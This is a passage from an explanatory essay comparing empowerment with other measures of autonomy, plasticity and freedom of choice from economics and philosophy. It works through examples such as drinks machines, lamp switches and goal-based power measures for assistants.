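The first person just follows the weather, and the second has no control over what comes next. Only the third scores on this measure, because we can tell from what that person did today what they will do tomorrow. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), a later research report, describes this kind of autonomy as closely related to memory.

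The compulsive tenant and a lighthouse that flashes on a timer could both score high on this measure, though a philosopher would call neither self-governing. The tenant's ritual is highly self-determined because it continues whatever happens outside. The same is true of the lighthouse's flashing, even if the lighthouse senses nothing and therefore has no empowerment.

The measure also needs to attribute behaviour correctly to the system or its environment. Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) explain in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* that $A_0$ suits systems that do not affect their environment. For a system that controls its environment, Bertschinger and colleagues use $A^* = I(X_{t+1};X_t)$. For example, a person might write plans on a calendar and then follow them. If the calendar counts as part of the environment,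 it already reveals what the person will do, so $A_0$ does not count writing the plans towards the person's autonomy.

Some cases remain unclear even with both formulas. If a person repeats yesterday's choice in good weather and reverses it in bad weather, $A_0$ is 1 bit but $A^*$ is 0 bits. The choice depends on the weather and the person's previous state together. Bertschinger and colleagues define a causal version of their measure that resolves many ambiguities when the structure of the interaction is known, but they say that joint effects like this one still can't be attributed to the agent or the environment alone.

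*Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata* (Albantakis, 2021) compares measures of this kind on small simulated agents evolved to solve a navigation task. Successful agents could have very different internal networks, some with feedback loops and some without. The paper's main question is whether such differences matter for autonomy. They can't affect empowerment if the agents have the same body, because the calculation leaves out the whole controller, including the network.

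### The enactive view

Enactive theories, which grew out of biology and cognitive science, tie autonomy to how living things maintain themselves. IAS-Research's *Outonomy project description* (2020) defines autonomy as a system's capacity to set up and follow the norms of its own functioning. A bacterium constantly rebuilds the membrane and machinery that keep it alive, and sugar is good for it because that process needs sugar. Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007), in *Autonomy*, call this kind of autonomy constitutive and distinguish it from behavioural autonomy. They observe that researchers tend to play down the difference between artificial and living agents when thinking about behaviour, and to treat it as absolute when thinking about self-constitution.

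Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, argue that empowerment can help bridge this gap. They start from two requirements that Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke set for enactive artificial agents in 2009. An agent must generate its own identity and regulate how it interacts with the world to avoid breakdown.

Guckelsberger and Salge argue for the first requirement from the fact that a living thing needs energy and materials. To get them, it must be able to act on the world and sense the results. An agent with zero empowerment has lost this ability, so it will eventually fall apart unless someone helps it. They conclude that zero empowerment marks the boundary of an agent's viability. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero protects its organisation, which in turn protects its empowerment. They compare this loop to *autopoiesis*, a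 term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela for a system that maintains its own organisation.

To meet the second requirement, an agent has to notice danger before it is too late, so it needs a finer distinction than alive or dead. Empowerment can provide a warning because it varies by degrees. Guckelsberger and Salge give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. Its empowerment is lower near the edge, where the agent is more likely to lose all control, so an agent that maximises empowerment will move towards the middle.

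They concede that maximising empowerment does not make an agent's existence precarious, so that has to come from the agent's body or surroundings. They also concede that their argument assumes something has already established a boundary between the agent and the world. Empowerment can be calculated for any boundary a researcher draws, including one around half an animal. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) describes a similar problem for information measures in general. Autonomy requires a system to make itself a distinct whole, but these measures often can't separate the system's contribution from the environment's.

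The argument also needs a closer link between empowerment and viability than exists. The patient under anaesthetic has zero empowerment but stays alive, because the body maintains itself without any choice of actions. A character in a computer game can have many bits of empowerment and nothing to maintain. The source of the norm matters too. If a programmer tells an agent to maximise empowerment, the agent follows the programmer's norm. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that empowerment is not truly emergent in such an agent, but consider it intrinsic enough because it depends only on the agent's own actions and sensors.

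Their argument is therefore strongest for an agent that already has a precarious body and whose processes happen to preserve its empowerment. Such an agent is autonomous because of its organisation, and its empowerment is a useful indicator of how well it is coping.

### Plasticity, the influence in the other direction

Pat's difficulty was that experience no longer affected what he did or thought. Abel and colleagues measure part of this with *plasticity*, the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. They use directed information, as in the closed-loop version of empowerment, but reverse the direction. If the agent acts first at each step, its plasticity over n steps in a given environment is

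$$\mathfrak{P} = \sum_{i=2}^{n} I(S_1,\dots,S_{i-1};\,A_i\,|\,A_1,\dots,A_{i-1}).$$

Each term measures how much the earlier readings help predict the next action for someone who already knows the earlier actions. An agent that ignores its sensors has zero plasticity, whether it always does the same thing or acts at random.

Abel and colleagues call plasticity the mirror of empowerment because an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. The proof uses the fact that an agent turns past events into actions and an environment turns past events into observations, so swapping the labels turns one into the other. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. Plasticity can therefore be a sign of open-mindedness or of being easily led. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) describes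 it as pressure from the environment on the agent, but notes that a high value can reflect useful adaptation.

Abel and colleagues conclude that no agent can maximise both its actual empowerment and its plasticity at once. Over the same n steps, the two add up to the mutual information between all the agent's actions and all its readings. That total can't exceed n times the logarithm of the number of possible actions or the number of possible readings, whichever is smaller.

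Suppose a person can see whether the lamp is on and whether it is dark outside, and passing clouds make it dark or light at random. The person chooses "on" or "off" at every step, so the limit is 1 bit per step.

| What the person does | Potential empowerment | Actual empowerment | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Always chooses "on" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
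| Chooses "on" after seeing that it is dark | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Does the same with a disconnected switch | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The values are averages per step over a long run. The third person makes the most sensible use of the lamp but has no actual empowerment, because anyone who knows what that person has seen can predict what the lamp will do. The trade-off doesn't affect potential empowerment, the quantity that Klyubin and colleagues defined, because a person can have a full range of options and still base every choice on circumstances.

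Even for actual empowerment, the conflict arises only near the limit. The person who always chooses "on" could increase either plasticity or empowerment without reducing the other. Hadi reports in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* that Abel stressed this point in a 2026 talk. In the discussion, the psychologist Alison Gopnik suggested that many animals begin life with high plasticity and low empowerment and gradually move towards the reverse.

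Maximising plasticity alone leads to strange results. In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) derived a method for doing this and tested it in a world with two states and two actions. The agent had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment, because the method looks for deterministic behaviour and a deterministic agent has no actual empowerment. In a larger world, the agent could cross a bridge either to a room where it could move freely or to one where every action took it to a random place. It chose the random room because unpredictable surroundings gave it the most to react to.

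Plasticity also shows that the free-choice assumption is one-sided. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, even one that stops at every red light, because its own past actions already fix what it will observe. Potential empowerment can be above zero in such an environment only because the calculation treats the agent's actions as open. Abel and colleagues define a similar potential version of plasticity by taking the maximum over a set of possible environments. They suggest that Pearl's interventions can give meaning to the idea that the environment might have been different, though someone still has to choose which differences to allow.

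Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This condition excludes a rock and a timer, but it is a test of agency and requires much less than self-government. According to Hadi, Abel acknowledged that the framework leaves out goals, intentions and internal models.

### What the bubble can mean

Salge, Glackin and Polani had a cognitive agent in mind when they wrote of a "bubble of autonomy", but the formula for empowerment does not depend on whether the agent has cognition. A crane with a given set of controls and instruments has the same empowerment whether its operator is skilled, drunk or following a blackmailer's orders, because the calculation leaves out the operator and covers every combination of the controls.

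"Autonomy" in this phrase can therefore mean independence from the surroundings at the moment of action. Within the bubble, what the agent senses next depends on which action it takes and is not fully determined by wind, walls or other people. The size of the bubble does not show whether the agent's desires are its own, whether its past determines its future, or whether it maintains itself as a living thing does. For the crane, someone would have to find out who is operating it and why.

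## Empowerment beside other measures of freedom of choice

Economists call the set of options open to a person an *opportunity set*. One example is the range of results that a crane's controls make possible for whoever operates it. Since the 1980s, economists and some philosophers have debated how to rank these sets by the freedom they offer. This debate developed independently of empowerment, so the comparisons with empowerment here come from the definitions, not from the economists' papers.

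Standard economic theory values an opportunity set by its best option, a rule known as *indirect utility*. In the lecture *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) points out that under this rule, a shopper who loses every option except the goods they would have bought anyway is as well off as before. Sen suggests that freedom may also matter for its own sake, and asks economists to distinguish how much freedom a person has from how much it contributes to their well-being.

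### Counting options

Jones and Sugden began the formal study of the amount of freedom in 1982. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, later arrived at some of the same ideas without knowing of that work. They proposed three axioms, where ∼ means "offers as much freedom as", ≻ means "offers more freedom than" and ≽ means "offers at least as much freedom as":

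- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: $\{x\} \sim \{y\}$ for any two options. Someone with only one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is.
- *Strict monotonicity*: $\{x,y\} \succ \{x\}$ if x and y are different. Two options are better than one.
- *Independence*: $A \succcurlyeq B$ if and only if $A \cup \{x\} \succcurlyeq B \cup \{x\}$, for any x in neither set. Adding the same new option to both sets does not change their order.

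Pattanaik and Xu proved that ranking finite sets by their number of options is the only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms.

Comparing {tea, coffee} with {juice, water} shows how the proof works. The first axiom gives {tea} ∼ {juice}, and adding coffee to both gives {tea, coffee} ∼ {juice, coffee}. The first axiom also gives {coffee} ∼ {water}, and adding juice to both gives {juice, coffee} ∼ {juice, water}. By transitivity, {tea, coffee} ∼ {juice, water}. The same step extends the result from sets of n options to sets of n + 1, so all sets of equal size tie.

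The last step is to show that larger sets rank higher. Strict monotonicity gives {tea, coffee} ≻ {tea}, and adding juice to both sets gives {tea, coffee, juice} ≻ {tea, juice}. Since all sets of two rank equally, a set of three ranks above every set of two. Repeating the argument extends the result to any difference in size.

Counting fails for infinite sets, such as all the places a person could walk to in a park. According to the survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Pattanaik and Xu later gave conditions that allow a ranking by volume, or by area in the park. Empowerment gives nearly the same ranking if the agent senses its position with weak noise of constant strength, because the number of places it can tell apart is then roughly proportional to the area. The two rankings differ for a person who may walk only along a line. A line has no area, so the ranking by area gives this person no more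 freedom than someone who has to stand still, but their empowerment is higher because they can choose among many distinguishable places.

### How empowerment fares on the axioms

In a deterministic world, empowerment ranks situations by their number of distinguishable outcomes. If we treat those outcomes as the options, empowerment satisfies all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms and gives their ranking.

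The result is different if the options are actions. Suppose a house has two doors to the garden, a and x, and one to the street, b. The occupant senses only whether they end up in the garden or the street.

| Doors the occupant may use | Number of doors | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 bits |
| b | 1 | 0 bits |
| a and x | 2 | 0 bits |
| b and x | 2 | 1 bit |

Empowerment still satisfies the first axiom, because a single action can never carry information. If x duplicates a but not b, adding x to {a} does not increase empowerment, which violates strict monotonicity. Empowerment also violates independence, because {a} and {b} have equal empowerment but adding x to both increases only the empowerment of {b}.

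Adding an action never lowers empowerment, even in a noisy world, because the agent can give the new action a probability of zero. Puppe and Xu, in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, regard this property as uncontroversial for any measure of freedom.

They also study a ranking that leaves out worthless options by counting only *essential* ones. An option is essential if removing it reduces the freedom the set offers. Counting every option is the special case in which every option is essential.

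Duplicates are a problem for this idea too. In the house with all three doors, closing either garden door leaves empowerment at 1 bit, so neither garden door is essential and only the street door is. But an occupant left with only the street door has 0 bits. Each garden door is therefore dispensable only while the other stays open.

Klyubin and colleagues describe actions with the same sensed results as a single "meta-action", which suggests a way to resolve the conflict. If a researcher merges the two garden doors into one option before applying the axioms, the conflict disappears in any deterministic world.

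### What an opportunity set takes for granted

The economists' framework assumes that a person can have any option in the set by choosing it. *Ranking Sets of Objects* notes a difficulty, raised by Kaushik Basu, when results depend on several people. In an economy of two people who trade with each other, if one of them chooses something different, prices may change and that person may no longer be able to afford the new choice. Their options may therefore not include everything their budget allows at current prices, though it seems natural to define them that way. The survey reports finding no published answer to the question of how to compare the same person's freedom in two different games.

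Calculating empowerment requires only the probability of each result given the person's action, so the calculation can include other people's behaviour as noise or as part of the context. This requires an assumption about how the others will behave. Shah and colleagues assumed that every agent makes full use of its freedom.

Neither framework accounts for why an option is missing. The survey gives the example of a person who cannot become a football player, either because of a physical handicap or because the state bans black people from playing. Many people would say the ban takes away more freedom. Sen makes a similar distinction between *positive* freedom, what a person can actually do, and *negative* freedom, the absence of restraint by other people or the state.

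Empowerment measures something close to positive freedom. Martin van Hees proposed measures of negative freedom that compare the options a person has with those they would have if nobody interfered. One could make the same comparison with empowerment by calculating it with and without the interference, but this requires knowing what the world would be like if nobody interfered.

### Options that are nearly the same

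Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) quotes Pattanaik and Xu themselves as calling it a "major failure" that the independence axiom ignores how similar the options are. For example, adding a second brand of aspirin to a medicine cabinet should increase freedom of choice less than adding an antihistamine.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, offer a way to measure the difference. They were thinking partly of Noah, who had to decide which species to save. Each species has certain attributes, each attribute has a value, and the diversity of a set is the total value of all the attributes that at least one member has:

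$$v(A) = \sum_{\text{attributes } k \text{ found in } A} \lambda_k.$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the value of attribute k. Suppose that, in the medicine cabinet example, relieving pain and relieving allergies are worth 10 each and each brand's own features are worth 1. One aspirin is then worth 11. Adding a second brand of aspirin raises the total to 12, while adding an antihistamine instead raises it to 22.

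In a deterministic world, the effective number of options, $2^{\mathfrak{E}}$, is a measure of this kind. Each distinguishable outcome is an attribute worth 1, and an action has that attribute if it leads to the outcome. A duplicate action adds nothing because it brings no new attribute. But all differences have the same weight. If a person can taste which brand of aspirin they took, the two brands count as being as different from each other as either is from the antihistamine. If the person can't sense any difference between the brands, the two count as one option.

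Noise makes empowerment sensitive to degrees of similarity, since it makes some results easier to confuse than others. It also means that empowerment can stop behaving like a measure of diversity. In Nehring and Puppe's formula for diversity, as long as no attribute has a negative value, a new member never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it, because the larger set may already contain some of the new member's attributes. Empowerment can violate this rule when there is noise.

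An option can add more empowerment when the agent already has more options. Suppose a lamp can have up to three buttons: "maybe" lights it half the time, "on" always does and "off" never does. If the agent has only "maybe", adding "on" raises empowerment from 0 to 0.32 bits. If it already has "maybe" and "off", adding "on" raises empowerment from 0.32 bits to 1 bit, a gain of 0.68. The second gain is larger because the result of "on" always differs from that of "off", but differs from that of "maybe" only half the time.

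Klemisch-Ahlert took a geometric approach. If options are points in a space, such as flats described by their size and distance from the city centre, their range is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. A new option adds freedom only if it lies outside that shape, so a flat halfway between two others in both size and distance adds none.

Empowerment would count such a flat as a new option, because a tenant can tell it apart from the other two. Klemisch-Ahlert's rule comes much closer to empowerment when each point is an action, described by the probabilities of its results. An action that lies between two others in this space adds no empowerment, because the agent can produce the same probabilities by choosing between those two at random.

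### Suppes and the choices people make

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, also measured freedom with Shannon's entropy, but used the proportion of people who actually chose each alternative as its probability. Suppes applied this measure to the popular vote in American presidential elections. The freest elections were those of 1860 and 1912, with 1.87 bits each, when several candidates won large shares. The least free, with 0.98 bits, was the 1964 election, when Lyndon Johnson defeated Barry Goldwater.

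Empowerment replaces these observed proportions with the probabilities that give the agent the most influence. If each of n options reliably leads to its own distinguishable outcome, empowerment is $\log_2 n$ whatever people choose, while Suppes's figure reaches $\log_2 n$ only when people choose all the options equally often.

Empowerment and Suppes's measure can differ substantially. One of his examples is an experiment in which 264 people repeatedly chose a can of soft drink from eight brands. Someone who could tell all eight apart had 3 bits of empowerment at each choice. Suppes calculated 1.85 bits from how often people chose each brand after their previous choice. His figure is lower because people preferred some brands and often repeated their last choice. For instance, people who had just chosen Coke chose it again 61% of the time.

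Suppes considers the objection that a fair election can end in a landslide. A result of 90% to 10% has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, even if the campaign was open and nobody pressured the voters. Suppes partly accepts the objection, but thinks that studying the campaign would usually lead to much the same verdict, because a free process would rarely produce such a one-sided result. Results are also much easier to measure than campaigns.

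The entropy measure can reflect voter intimidation, which counting the names on a ballot misses. If voters are too frightened to choose the opposition, nearly all of them will vote for the ruler, and the entropy will be close to zero. But it will also be close to zero if nearly all of them freely choose the same candidate. Suppes admits that the causes can't be inferred from the measure. The ballot itself gives each voter 1 bit of empowerment in both cases, since they can mark either name and see which one they marked.

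Empowerment and Suppes's measure treat identical options similarly. The economist Ken Binmore asked about an election between two candidates with the same politics. Suppes's answer is to list the properties that matter to the voters and merge candidates who have the same ones into a single type. This election then has zero entropy, however the votes fall. Empowerment merges options that an agent can't tell apart, whereas Suppes merges those whose differences people consider irrelevant. Two candidates with the same policies and different faces are one type for Suppes, but empowerment counts them as two outcomes for a voter who can see them.

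### Flexibility about future tastes

*A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979), the classic economic account of keeping one's options open, models a person who chooses an opportunity set now and one option from it later. Suppose someone is booking a restaurant for next week and doesn't know whether they will want fish or meat. They may prefer a restaurant that serves both to one that serves only fish or only meat. Someone certain of wanting fish would be just as happy with the fish restaurant.

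Kreps values a set A by averaging over the tastes the person might have when the time comes:

$$V(A) = \sum_{s} \pi(s)\,\max_{x \in A} u(x,s).$$

Here $s$ is a possible future taste, $\pi(s)$ is its probability, and $u(x,s)$ is how much a person with that taste would enjoy option $x$. If the person is equally likely to want fish or meat, and the meal they want is worth 10 and the other 0, then a restaurant that serves only one is worth 5, and a restaurant that serves both is worth 10.

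Kreps proved that a ranking of sets has this form exactly when it satisfies two conditions. First, a set must be at least as good as each of its subsets. Second, if adding B to A brings no benefit, then adding B to a set that contains both A and any other options C must also bring none.

Empowerment meets both conditions in a deterministic world, and we can write down suitable tastes. Suppose there are M possible outcomes and the person will want exactly one of them, with each equally likely. If getting the wanted outcome is worth 1, then $V(A) = N/M$, where N is the number of outcomes that the actions in A can produce. This ranks sets exactly as empowerment does. A person with no idea what they will want should therefore choose the situation with the highest empowerment, which makes the intuition about the corkscrew precise.

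With noise, this justification can fail. Suppose a panel has four buttons:

- "Green" lights a green lamp 70% of the time and otherwise sounds a buzzer.
- "Red" does the same with a red lamp.
- "Either" lights one of the two lamps at random and never sounds the buzzer.
- "Buzzer" always sounds the buzzer.

"Green" and "red" alone give 0.7 bits, and adding "either" leaves the value at 0.7. "Green", "red" and "buzzer" together give 0.88 bits. Adding "either" to these three raises the value, because "either" and "buzzer" alone give a full bit. "Either" always lights a lamp and "buzzer" never does.

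This breaks Kreps's second condition, so no list of possible tastes for the buttons can reproduce the ranking. A measure that adds up the best available chance of each result does have Kreps's form. This is the degree-1 measure in Modirshanechi and colleagues' study of room choices. It depends on how likely people are to get what they want, not on how much their choice reveals.

Many lists of tastes can fit the same ranking in Kreps's theorem, so the tastes are hard to interpret. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) made the list essentially unique by using a richer set of choices. They also allowed a person to prefer fewer options, as when someone on a diet chooses a restaurant that serves no desserts. Empowerment cannot express this preference, because adding an action never lowers empowerment.

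Flexibility can be useful even to people who are certain of their tastes. Salvador Barberà and Birgit Grodal considered a diner who knows what they want, but not whether the kitchen will have run out of it. A longer menu insures against that. An empowerment calculation can include this risk in the probabilities of the results, but it doesn't include which dish the diner prefers.

### Three bad options

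Amartya Sen objects to counting mainly because it ignores how good the options are. A choice among three bad options seems to offer less freedom than a choice among three good ones. In an example quoted in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Sen wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may only hop on one leg, and in the other he may only walk normally. The first axiom implies that the two cases offer equal freedom, which Sen calls absurd. He concludes that we cannot separate effective freedom from our preferences.

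The same objection applies to empowerment. A patient who can choose among three cures and a prisoner who can choose among three punishments both have an empowerment of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, if each choice leads to a result distinguishable from the others.

The philosopher Ian Carter and others reply that freedom has a value apart from the worth of particular options. On this view, the prisoner's options are terrible, but a measure of freedom should still reflect how many there are. *Ranking Sets of Objects* describes several reasons for valuing choice in this way. John Stuart Mill thought making choices develops a person's faculties and letting people choose keeps a society diverse. Robert Nozick thought people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plans.

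These reasons support Carter's distinction, but they don't fully support simply counting options. It takes no judgement to choose between a good apple and a rotten one, so Mill's argument gives little reason to value the rotten apple as an extra option. Robert Sugden adds that even a good option can reduce the need for judgement. If a person finds it hard to choose between three options, adding a fourth that is obviously better than all of them makes the choice easy.

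Jones and Sugden tried to count only significant options, those that some reasonable person in the same position would prefer to all the others. They found that this conflicts with the first of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms. Suppose that every reasonable person prefers the good apple:

1. {good, rotten} offers more freedom than {rotten}, because the good apple is a significant addition.
2. {rotten} offers as much freedom as {good}, because neither offers a choice.
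3. {good} offers as much freedom as {good, rotten}, because the rotten apple is an insignificant addition.

Together these steps imply that {good, rotten} offers more freedom than itself, so at least one of them must be wrong. Sen would reject the second. The third fails for empowerment, because adding the rotten apple gives 1 bit to anyone who can taste the difference between the two apples.

Some measures fall between indirect utility, where only the best option matters, and Pattanaik and Xu's count of options. *Notes on Effective Freedom* compares opportunity sets across a collection of preferences that a person might have. This method can reduce to indirect utility if the collection contains a single preference, and can produce the count if the collection is varied enough. Foster's related paper, *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010), examines no preferences, one preference and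 several preferences within a common framework. In a deterministic world, empowerment lies at the same end of this range as the count, because it rules out no preference among distinguishable outcomes.

That position suits a measure that has to work for bacteria and robots as well as people, because it doesn't require deciding what any of them want. It is harder to defend for comparing people's lives. We know that nearly everyone would rather have the cures, and a measure that ignores this can mislead anyone who assumes a high score is good. Carter's distinction resolves Sen's objection only if people read the score as an amount of choice and judge the value of that choice separately.

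### Four drinks machines

A small example shows how the measures differ. Four machines have the following buttons:

- Machine 1 has one button for tea and one for coffee.
- Machine 2 has two buttons for the same tea and one for coffee.
- Machine 3 has tea, coffee and a "surprise" button that gives tea or coffee with equal probability.
- Machine 4 has salt water, vinegar and cold dishwater.

The customer senses only the drink. For diversity, each drink has a temperature and a taste, and each attribute is worth 1. For Suppes's measure, three quarters of customers choose tea at Machines 1 and 2 and the rest choose coffee. At Machine 3, half choose tea, a quarter coffee and a quarter the surprise, and at Machine 4 everyone chooses salt water. For Kreps's measure, a customer is equally likely to want tea or coffee tomorrow. The drink they want is worth 10, the other is worth 4, and the drinks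 from Machine 4 are worth nothing.

| Machine | Number of buttons | Empowerment | Diversity | Suppes's entropy | Kreps's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tea, coffee | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 0.81 bits | 10 |
| 2. Tea, same tea, coffee | 3 | 1 bit | 3 | 0.81 bits | 10 |
| 3. Tea, coffee, surprise | 3 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.5 bits | 10 |
| 4. Three bad drinks | 3 | 1.58 bits | 4 | 0 bits | 0 |

The figure for Suppes's entropy at Machine 2 treats the two tea buttons as one type.

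The surprise button adds nothing to empowerment. Suppose a customer presses it with probability w. Splitting that probability equally between the tea and coffee buttons would leave H(S) unchanged, because both drinks would appear as often as before, but it would reduce H(S|A) from w bits to zero, because each button pressed would determine the drink. Using the surprise button therefore lowers the mutual information by w bits, so the maximum is the same as for Machine 1. The button also adds nothing to Kreps's value, because it is worth 7 on average to either type of customer, and both can get a drink worth 10 by pressing another button. It does raise Suppes's figure, because customers use it.

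Machine 4 has the highest empowerment and diversity, but the lowest score on Kreps's and Suppes's measures. Its score is lowest on Kreps's measure because nobody would want the drinks, and on Suppes's only because all the customers make the same choice. If they chose each of the three options equally often, Suppes's figure would rise to 1.58 bits and Machine 4 would come first.

Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied a rule that could settle the matter. It ranks sets by their best option and uses the number of options only to break ties. If empowerment is the tie-breaker instead, the rule ranks the first three machines equally and Machine 4 last for a customer who wants tea. This also literally follows Klyubin and colleagues' advice to keep one's options open, everything else being equal. Everything else is not equal for this customer, because Machine 4 has no tea.

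## Influence compared with getting what one wants

The customer who wanted tea at the fourth drinks machine had three options but could not get tea. All three were bad, which was Sen's complaint about counting options. Options can also be harmless but irrelevant to what a person wants.

Suppose a hospital patient has a dial that sets the wallpaper to any of 1,024 colours. The patient can tell the colours apart, but nobody cares which one is showing. A second patient has two buttons and presses one each evening. One brings a painkiller, the other brings a visitor, and both always work. The first patient has 512 times as many options, and an empowerment of $\log_2 1{,}024 = 10$ bits compared with the second patient's 1 bit.

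If a third patient has both the dial and the buttons and can use them independently, the total is 11 bits. Disconnecting the buttons would reduce the total by 1 bit, while fixing the colour of the wallpaper would reduce it by 10. These figures measure influence correctly, but they are a poor guide to whether patients can get what they want, and a better guide has to take goals into account.

### Power over possible goals

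Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that does this without assuming anyone knows what a person wants. It starts from a list of goals the person might have. Each goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the visitor is at the bedside. The *attainment* of a goal g, written C(g), is the probability that the person would reach it if they pursued it, with a discount if this takes time. *Individual power* combines the attainments of all the goals on the list:

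$$W = \log_2 \sum_g C(g)^{\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a set of axioms. For example, adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, and a person's power in two independent situations must add up. Another axiom requires a preference for reliability, which makes the exponent ζ greater than 1, and they suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power, while someone who has an even chance of attaining any one of four goals has $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4})$, or 0 bits.

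The sum resembles the one in Modirshanechi and colleagues' study of room choices, but it covers goals instead of next states. It also uses a model of how the person would actually behave, which may include mistakes, whereas Modirshanechi and colleagues assumed the person would take the best action.

If the possible goals are the painkiller and the visitor, the two buttons give 1 bit of individual power. The dial gives the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham rule out such values by requiring the list of goals to cover every state, so that the person always has at least one goal already met. But if the list includes each colour as a goal, the dial gives 10 bits again. The result depends on which goals someone chooses to list.

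Individual power can be higher than empowerment. For the switch that fails one time in ten, with "lamp on" and "lamp off" as the goals and ζ equal to 1, individual power is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9)$, or 0.85 bits, while empowerment is only 0.53 bits. Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a single choice, individual power is at least as high as empowerment if every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person always picks the best action.

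### From attainment to influence

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected the two measures through a third, *goal revelation*. This is the mutual information I(G; ξ) between the person's goal G and the path ξ that the world takes. It measures how much an observer would learn about the goal by watching what happens, if the observer knew the N possible goals and initially considered them equally likely. Goal revelation can't exceed $\log_2 N$, and it is zero if the person would behave in the same way whatever their goal.

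For any starting state and number of steps, the measures satisfy

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

Here s is the starting state, and B(s) is a minimum level of revelation that follows from individual power. I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the person's actual actions to the path. Empowerment here means the closed-loop version that counts whole paths.

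The inequality on the right holds because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the person could behave. Their actual behaviour is one of these, so it can't produce more information than the maximum.

The middle inequality holds because the goal can affect the path only through the person's actions. Those actions may also vary for reasons unrelated to the goal, such as hesitation or experimentation. This variation adds to the directed information but carries no information about the goal. If the goal and the events so far completely determine what the person does, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

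For the inequality on the left, suppose the observer guesses the goal by checking which one the person reached. If people usually reach the goal they pursue, this guess is usually right, so the path must reveal a good deal. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error rates to remaining uncertainty, turns this argument into a number:

$$B = \log_2 N - H(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^W}{N}.$$

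H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e, where e is an upper limit on how often the guess is wrong. The formula applies until e reaches (N − 1)/N, the error rate of blind guessing, and beyond that B is zero. The formula holds only if no path satisfies two goals at once. If each of four goals is attained 80% of the time and ζ is 1, then e is 0.2 and B is 2 − 0.72 − 0.32 = 0.96 bits.

B rises with individual power, so an assistant that increases a person's individual power also increases the guaranteed minimum of goal revelation. There is no similar guarantee in the other direction, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show with two examples in which a larger quantity is high while attainment is zero.

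### Seven switches and four doors

In the first example, a person in a hall wants to enter one of four rooms. The hall also has a board with seven on-off switches, which do not affect the rooms. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches respond, and the person has three steps.

If only the switches respond, the person can flip any one of the seven, or none, at each of the three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible paths, or 9 bits. If only the doors respond, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore connect the switches and leave every door shut.

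The preference remains even when counting only final states instead of whole paths. The switches can end up in 64 arrangements, or 6 bits, while the person can end up in only five places, or 2.32 bits. Adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit.

If only the switches work, someone who wants to enter a room has no useful action to take, so goal revelation is zero. The person could use the switches to signal which room they want, but that would reveal at most 2 bits. The signal would help only if somebody read it and opened the door, which would make the switches door controls.

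### Swapped buttons

In the second example, a person has two goals and a button for each. Each button works 90% of the time, and the rest of the time the person sees the same failure whichever button they pressed. Suppose someone swaps the wires, and the person keeps pressing the button that used to be right.

| Arrangement | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Attainment of each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
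| Only the switches respond | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| Only the doors respond | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Buttons wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 90% |
| Buttons swapped | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0% |

The empowerment values for the buttons assume that the person has no other actions. An observer who knows about the swap can still infer the person's goal from the result, because each goal leads to a different result, although always the wrong one. The same is true for any number of goals if the rewiring leaves none of them with its original result.

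Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had noticed the same problem with keyboards. If someone rearranges the keys at random, each key still types a different letter, so the information passing from keypress to letter is unchanged. They assumed that people give more erratic commands when an interface is confusing, so they added a second term, the information that the current situation carries about the user's command. On 540,000 examples of people using keyboards and eye-gaze interfaces, the combined score had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with success at the task. Erratic behaviour is thus a useful warning sign, but it would be absent in someone who consistently presses the wrong button.

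If the person learns of the swap, they press the other button, and attainment rises from 0% to 90%. Empowerment and goal revelation both stay at 0.9 bits, as they did for the agent that mistook one room for another. The proof that attainment can fall to zero holds the person's behaviour fixed, so it applies to someone who has not yet found out about the swap or cannot adapt to it.

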